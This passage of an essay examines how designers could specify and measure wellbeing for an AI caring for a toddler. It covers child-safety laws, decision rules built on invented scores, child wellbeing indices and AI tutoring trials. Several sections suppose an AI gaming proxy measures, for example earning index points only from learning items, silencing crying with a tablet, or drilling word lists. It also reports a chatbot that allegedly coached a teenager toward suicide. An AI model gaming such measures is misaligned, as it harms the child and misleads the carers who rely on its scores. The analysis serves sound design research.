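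California has since added Adam's Law to its rules. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot had "coached" him, according to Education Week. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The laws signed with it include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

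In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals and encourage offline relationships. Anthropic instead requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18.

None of these documents sets out a theory of wellbeing, but each fits some theories better than others.

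| | Closest view of wellbeing | Children too young to type |
|---|---|---|
| UN Committee on the Rights of the Child | an objective list, with the child's views as one item | mentions babies, but not AI |
| UNICEF's principles | an objective list that stresses development and agency | calls for designs that fit each stage of development |
| California's laws | none in particular, since every theory counts the worst harms as bad | focus on users of chatbots and social media |
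| OpenAI's principles for teenagers | objective goods, such as safety and friendship, ahead of immediate wishes | start at 13 |

California's lawmakers have in effect rejected the simplest preference-based view for children, because session limits make little sense if the time a child chooses to spend with a chatbot shows how much good it does her. But an age check does not protect a baby whose parents set up the account.

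UNICEF comes closest to addressing a child like Mira. In *Artificial intelligence for children*, it calls early childhood a pivotal period and asks for more research on how exposure to AI affects young children, but that request doesn't set a rule for their care. One of its five principles is that a child should have a genuine ability to say no without losing access. For Mira, that might mean that when she shoves a talking bear under the sofa, it stays quiet until someone fetches it, and she can still have her favourite story the next day.

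## How could the target be written down and checked?

An engineer needs a rule for choosing between ways of looking after Mira, because she can't train an AI on the phrase "best interests". Later she needs evidence that the rule was good for Mira.

### Three rules for the same puzzle

Suppose the designers compare four policies for the times when two-year-old Mira gets upset over a puzzle. The AI can play her a video, coach her through the puzzle, call her grandmother every time, or take turns with her grandmother helping her. The designers score each policy out of 10 for its effects over several months, and a higher score is always better. These scores are invented.

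| | Relief from distress | Skill | Relationship | Later options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| AI coaches her | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 26 |
| Grandmother helps | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 25 |
| They take turns | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The simplest rule is a weighted score, in which the AI multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If all four goods have a weight of 1, coaching wins by one point. If relationship has a weight of 1.2, her grandmother wins 26.8 to 26.6. Changing the weight on distress while the others stay at 1 can make any of three options win.

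| Weight on distress | Video | AI coaches her | Grandmother helps | They take turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| 2 | 23 | 31 | 32 | 30 |
| 7 | 68 | 56 | 67 | 60 |

Her grandmother ranks above coaching once the weight passes 1.5, and the video ranks above her grandmother once it passes 6.5. Few people would defend a weight of 7, but nobody knows how to show that the right weight is 1.4 rather than 1.6.

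A weighted score also lets a surplus of one good make up for a shortage of another. With equal weights, coaching scores highest because Mira learns so much from it, although it gives her little time with anyone who loves her. Skelton allows that the distribution of goods in a child's life may matter as well as their sum.

Under a rule of minimum levels, the AI keeps only the policies that reach a certain score on every good, then picks the one with the highest total. The first step is London and Heidari's threshold. The second answers a complaint that *Positive Alignment* makes about AI safety work in general, that a system built only to avoid harm can settle anywhere in a wide region that is "not-unsafe" but not especially good for people. With a minimum of 4, the video fails on three goods and coaching fails on relationship. The grandmother policy then beats taking turns, with a total of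 25 to 24.

The weights matter less under this rule, but the minimums matter a great deal. If the designers lower the minimum for relationship to 3, coaching wins again. If they raise the minimum for skill to 5, only taking turns passes.

The designers could instead look for a policy that is acceptable on every plausible theory. Suppose they consult three people. A hedonist gives distress three-quarters of the weight and relationship a quarter, because she expects good company to make Mira happy later. A list theorist averages distress, skill and relationship. A defender of the open future considers only later options. Each accepts any policy that scores at least two-thirds as high as her favourite.

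| | Hedonist | List theorist | Defender of the open future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 7.3 | 4.0 | 2 |
| AI coaches her | 4.5 | 5.7 | 9 |
| Grandmother helps | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| They take turns | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Lowest acceptable score | 5.0 | 4.4 | 6 |

None of the three ranks taking turns first, but it is the only policy they all accept. The two-thirds standard is arbitrary. If it were half, everything except the video would pass, and if it were three-quarters, nothing would. The designers also have to decide which theories are plausible enough to give their defenders a veto. Without the defender of the open future, help from the child's grandmother would pass too.

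The three rules give three different policies for the same scores, but none of them favors the video unless distress has more than six times the weight of anything else. With scores like these, the designers could rule out the video as a routine response before they agreed on who should help Mira instead. They would also have a reason to prefer minimum levels to a weighted score if they expected the AI to put most of its effort into whichever good was easiest to raise.

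### What a measure of wellbeing has to cover

All of these rules need actual numbers in the table. A measure that fits *Toward a Theory of Child Well-Being* must cover both of Alexandrova's conditions, preparation for the future and engagement with the world now. Raghavan and Alexandrova don't let a gain in one make up for a loss in the other, so they would reject combining the two into a single weighted score.

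They also draw out several requirements for measurement:

- A measure should include objective outcomes, such as health and safety, as well as the child's own perceptions. Her perceptions may count for more as she matures.
- It should fit her stage of development. One European index asks about toothbrushing for younger children and about work for older ones.
- It should not assume that a disabled child is doing badly.
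- It should take account of where she lives, which makes comparisons between countries risky.
- It should not assume that there is one right way to bring up a child. An indicator that counts breastfeeding at age two, for example, presupposes a mother who is present and has milk.
- It should combine final outcomes with indicators that depend on earlier ones, as going to preschool depends on surviving infancy.

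A measure that counted only bedtime stories read by a mother would break the fifth requirement, because Mira would score lower when her grandmother reads to her instead.

Most existing measures fall short of this theory. Kang, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Using Concept Mapping to Assess the Theoretical Congruence and Content Validity*, sorted 540 domains from 82 measures of child wellbeing. Many covered milestones or problems rather than children's immediate experience. Some items labelled as wellbeing recorded adversity. An AI trained on such items might learn to protect Mira from adversity but not to give her experiences she enjoys.

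### Twenty questions about a toddler

UNICEF's *Early Childhood Development Index 2030* (ECDI2030) covers children from 24 to 59 months, so it would include Mira. An interviewer asks her mother or main carer 20 questions about what she can do and how she behaves. *Home caregiving, early learning and the development of preschool-aged children in Vanuatu* (2026) explains that eleven questions concern learning, such as whether she can say ten or more words. Five concern health, such as whether she can walk on uneven ground without falling. Four concern psychological and social wellbeing, including whether she gets along with other children and how often she seems very sad.

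The child's score is a number out of 20, and the score she needs to count as "on track" rises with age.

| Age in months | Score needed |
|---|---|
| 24–29 | 7 |
| 30–35 | 9 |
| 36–41 | 11 |
| 42–47 | 13 |
| 48–59 | 15 |

Fifteen specialists in child development helped set these scores. For each question, they imagined 100 mothers whose children were only just on track and estimated how many would say yes. They then saw how many real children in Mexico and the State of Palestine would pass, and revised their estimates.

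*Using UNICEF's Early Child Development Index 2030 to identify young children* (2025) examined 92,506 children in 23 national surveys and found that answers to the learning questions were consistent with one another in every country. It is harder to show that a carer's answers match what a child can do. Seiden, McCoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and concurrent validity of caregiver reported early childhood development assessments*, compared the index with a direct test, in which a trained assessor spent about half an hour doing activities with each child. The 487 children were Tanzanian, aged about three and a half to six, and all had mothers living with HIV. The two sets of scores were related, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, but a carer could still easily be wrong about a particular child.

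That matters less for the index's intended purpose, which is to describe populations. A company could use the index to compare thousands of children who have its AI with thousands who don't. But it isn't suitable for assessing or screening one child, so the AI shouldn't use it to decide how Mira is doing.

The overall score would be an even worse training signal. The developers considered requiring a minimum number of points in each domain but decided against it, partly because very few children in the trial data passed overall while doing badly in one domain. But the children in the trial had ordinary upbringings. An AI rewarded for getting Mira to 7 points could get all seven from the learning questions, and her sadness and her trouble with other children would not reduce its reward.

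### Asking what a child is able to do and be

The index mostly records what children can already do, while a capability measure covers what they have the opportunity to do. Husbands, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) created a capability measure for children aged 11 to 15, called ICECAP-CYP, in *The development of a capability wellbeing measure in economic evaluation for children*. They interviewed 19 children and 14 parents in England. Each child wrote what mattered to her on sticky notes and placed the most important ones closest to a picture of herself.

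The researchers turned the interviews into eight items: fun, learning and experiencing new things, love and friendship, emotional support, achievement, identity and choice, physical safety, and thinking positively about the future. A child rates each item at one of four levels, illustrated with pictures of full or empty cups. The researchers had also tried pictures of growing plants, but some children found them depressing.

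All 19 children talked about fun. The parents didn't mention fun or learning new things as important, though they did talk about love, safety and confidence. They may have taken fun for granted, but if the researchers had interviewed only parents, two of the eight items might be missing.

The University of Bristol's *ICECAP-CYP* describes a version for ages 6 to 11 that has seven items and puts fun and play first. Neither version yet has a value set, the table of weights for turning a child's answers into a single score. Research is still under way there on whether the version for older children is valid, reliable and sensitive to change. The university's *Children and Young People Measures* describes a version for children from birth to five that is still in development. It relies on interviews with parents, since children that young can't take part. Its developers will need to watch for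 goods that parents forget to mention.

EQ-TIPS, an experimental measure of health-related quality of life for children up to 47 months old, also covers Mira's age. *Measuring health-related quality of life in infants and toddlers* (Powell, Rencz and colleagues, 2026) describes its seven items: movement, eating or drinking, sleep, pain, managing emotions, interacting with others, and play. A parent or other observer rates how the child is that day. Like hospital pain scales, the measure concentrates on what an observer can see.

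Powell and colleagues warn against mistaking ordinary development for a better life. Mira will walk more steadily in six months whoever looks after her, so an AI shouldn't get credit for that. They also want to keep a parent's wellbeing out of the child's score, because if the AI lets Mira's father sleep, he may describe her more cheerfully even if she hasn't changed.

Even a well-chosen item can reward the wrong behaviour. EQ-TIPS asks whether the child can be comforted when she is upset. This is a sensible question about an ordinary toddler, but Mira would score well on it if a tablet always stopped her crying.

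### Do parents and children agree?

Since a toddler can't fill in a questionnaire, most of these measures depend on adults to answer for her. Researchers can test how far to trust adults' answers by comparing parents' answers with those of children old enough to answer for themselves. They usually report an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if parents' and children's scores match exactly and close to 0 if a parent's score gives almost no information about her child's.

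In *Factors influencing agreement between child self-report and parent proxy-reports* (2006), Cremeens, Eiser and Blades gave a quality-of-life questionnaire to 149 healthy children aged five and a half to eight and a half, and to 103 of their parents. Overall child-parent agreement was only 0.09. Other studies have found much higher agreement. *Early intervention influences positively quality of life* (2015) reported 0.60 for nine-year-olds, most of whom were born prematurely. *An observational study of patient versus parental perceptions* (2012) found 0.61 for patients aged 8 to 18 with chronic pain, but only 30% of the patient-parent pairs gave closely matching scores.

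Agreement also depends on the question.

| | Nine-year-olds, most born prematurely | Children with HIV in Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Emotional | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Friends or social life | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| School | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The Nepali figures come from *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS* (2026). In both studies parents did worst on school, perhaps because they aren't there. A parent who spends all day with a toddler may know her better than these figures suggest. But if an AI takes over most of the day, the parent will see less of the child, and the parent's ratings may become less accurate when the designers need them most.

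Designers also cannot simply correct for optimistic parents, because parents are not always more optimistic than their children. In the study by Cremeens and colleagues, parents of healthy children rated quality of life higher than the children did. But parents of children with cancer tend to report more problems than their children do, according to the review *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia* (2026).

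Researchers disagree about when children can answer for themselves. The same review accepts children's own reports from about age 5 if the questionnaire suits young children. *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* (2026) notes that most questionnaires start at age 8, and that translated versions have often worked less well with younger children than the American original. *Qualitative research with patients and caregivers* (2022) cites stricter guidance that children's reports on their health are inconsistent between ages 8 and 11 and reliable from 12.

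Children gradually become better at reporting their own wellbeing. In *Measuring mental wellbeing in children aged 5 to 12 years* (2025), a wellbeing questionnaire had an internal reliability of 0.66 for children aged five to seven and 0.78 for those aged eight to twelve, though the younger group had only 43 children. Internal reliability measures how consistently a child answers related questions, and researchers often want at least 0.7. Better design may help. *Enabling six- to ten-year-old children to self-report their wellbeing* (2025) describes a version of one questionnaire that uses video to help children who can't yet read well.

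A simple question about Mira's life could therefore be useful from age five or six, but relying on her answer alone would be unwise. The link between a parent's presence and agreement may mean that parents help children understand the questions, or that children say what the parent expects. A child could try to please a friendly machine in the same way, so someone other than the AI should ask the question.

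### Good practice and poor learning

Education offers a clear example of a proxy diverging from its target. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gave Turkish high-school pupils access to GPT-4, now an old model, while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Another version gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving answers. Its users did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as pupils who had never had AI.

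A designer who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both versions were great successes. The harm appeared only when the researchers took the AI away.

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 give a more mixed picture.

| Trial | Learners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | school pupils whose teachers led the sessions for eight weeks | maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and stronger pupils gained most |
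| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee | small gains, much like those from the same learning software without AI; pupils rarely used the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | students of 30 instructors at a US university | final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course |

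The trials differ in country, age, subject and software, so we can't tell from them which difference matters. The teachers in Sierra Leone may have made sure that pupils used the tutor to think, but nobody has isolated that effect. The trials do rule out any general claim that AI tutors help or harm.

All these learners were also roughly ten or more years older than Mira, and they could read, type and decide to ask for help. A toddler's nearest equivalent to their practice is finishing a puzzle while the AI tells her which piece to turn. To find out whether she has learned anything, someone has to give her a similar puzzle with the AI switched off. The same check would work for other parts of the target. If Mira calms down quickly with the AI, her father can see whether she also calms down with him on a day without it.

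### Testing the AI instead of the child

A company can test an AI before any child uses it. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) provides 200 prompts written to provoke unsafe replies, covering ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (2025) has 1,283 prompts and adds a group from birth to six. It tested 47 language models and found that the more interactive ones tended to be less suitable for a child's age, which is worrying in a toy whose maker wants children to keep talking to it.

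Those scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what families use now. The format also doesn't suit Mira, who doesn't type prompts. The attachment test for the dinosaur robot suits her better because it uses recordings of real children with their carers.

*Positive Alignment* points out that most tests of AI models look for failures. A model can pass such a test by refusing a dangerous request and still bore a three-year-old. A more useful test for a caretaker would simulate a whole day and check whether the AI waited before helping, called a person when it should have, and stayed quiet while two children invented a game. This would measure only the AI's behaviour, so someone would still have to show that behaving this way is good for children.

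### The results come too late

Suppose the company replaces the model behind Mira's AI once a year. By the time she is eight, when a researcher can test her reading and ask her about her life, six models will have helped to bring her up, and the company will have withdrawn at least five of them. If she is doing badly, it will be very hard to tell which models contributed.

Engineers can't wait six years for a training signal, so they will want an early measure that predicts the later outcome. The measures available in infancy predict it weakly. The Tanzanian mothers answered questions about their children's development when the children were about a year old. Seiden and colleagues found that these answers had correlations below 0.2 with the children's scores about four years later, and explained about 3% of the differences in those scores. Prediction improves with age. In a Colombian study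 that Seiden and colleagues review, tests at 19 to 30 months had correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 with IQ several years later. Even a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the differences in IQ unexplained.

Training on an early measure could weaken even that link. Suppose toddlers who know more words tend to read better later, partly because adults talk with them a lot. An AI that drilled Mira on a list of words could raise her score without giving her those conversations. Low distress scores can also mislead, because a child may cry less when she has no reason to expect that anyone will come. Raghavan and Alexandrova describe visitors to orphanages who were struck by how little the children cried.

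A randomised trial would give better evidence. It would need about 1,570 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A company with a million customers could reach that number if enough families agreed to take part, but it would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

Testing a policy would make more sense than testing a particular model. Researchers could randomly assign families to an AI that calls a person first when a toddler is upset, or to one that first tries to help on its own. The company could keep replacing the model, provided each new one passed a short test of whether it followed the family's assigned policy. The trial would measure the effect of calling a person first, which will still be possible in ten years. The result would be less reliable if later models followed the policy much more skilfully than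 earlier ones, or if families dropped out.

Some parts of the target take years to check, but Mira's carers can see this week whether she is playing, exploring and going to someone she trusts when she is frightened. If the AI makes her give up much of that for the sake of her reading at eight, she loses it now for a predicted benefit, and nobody has yet tested that prediction on a child brought up with an AI.
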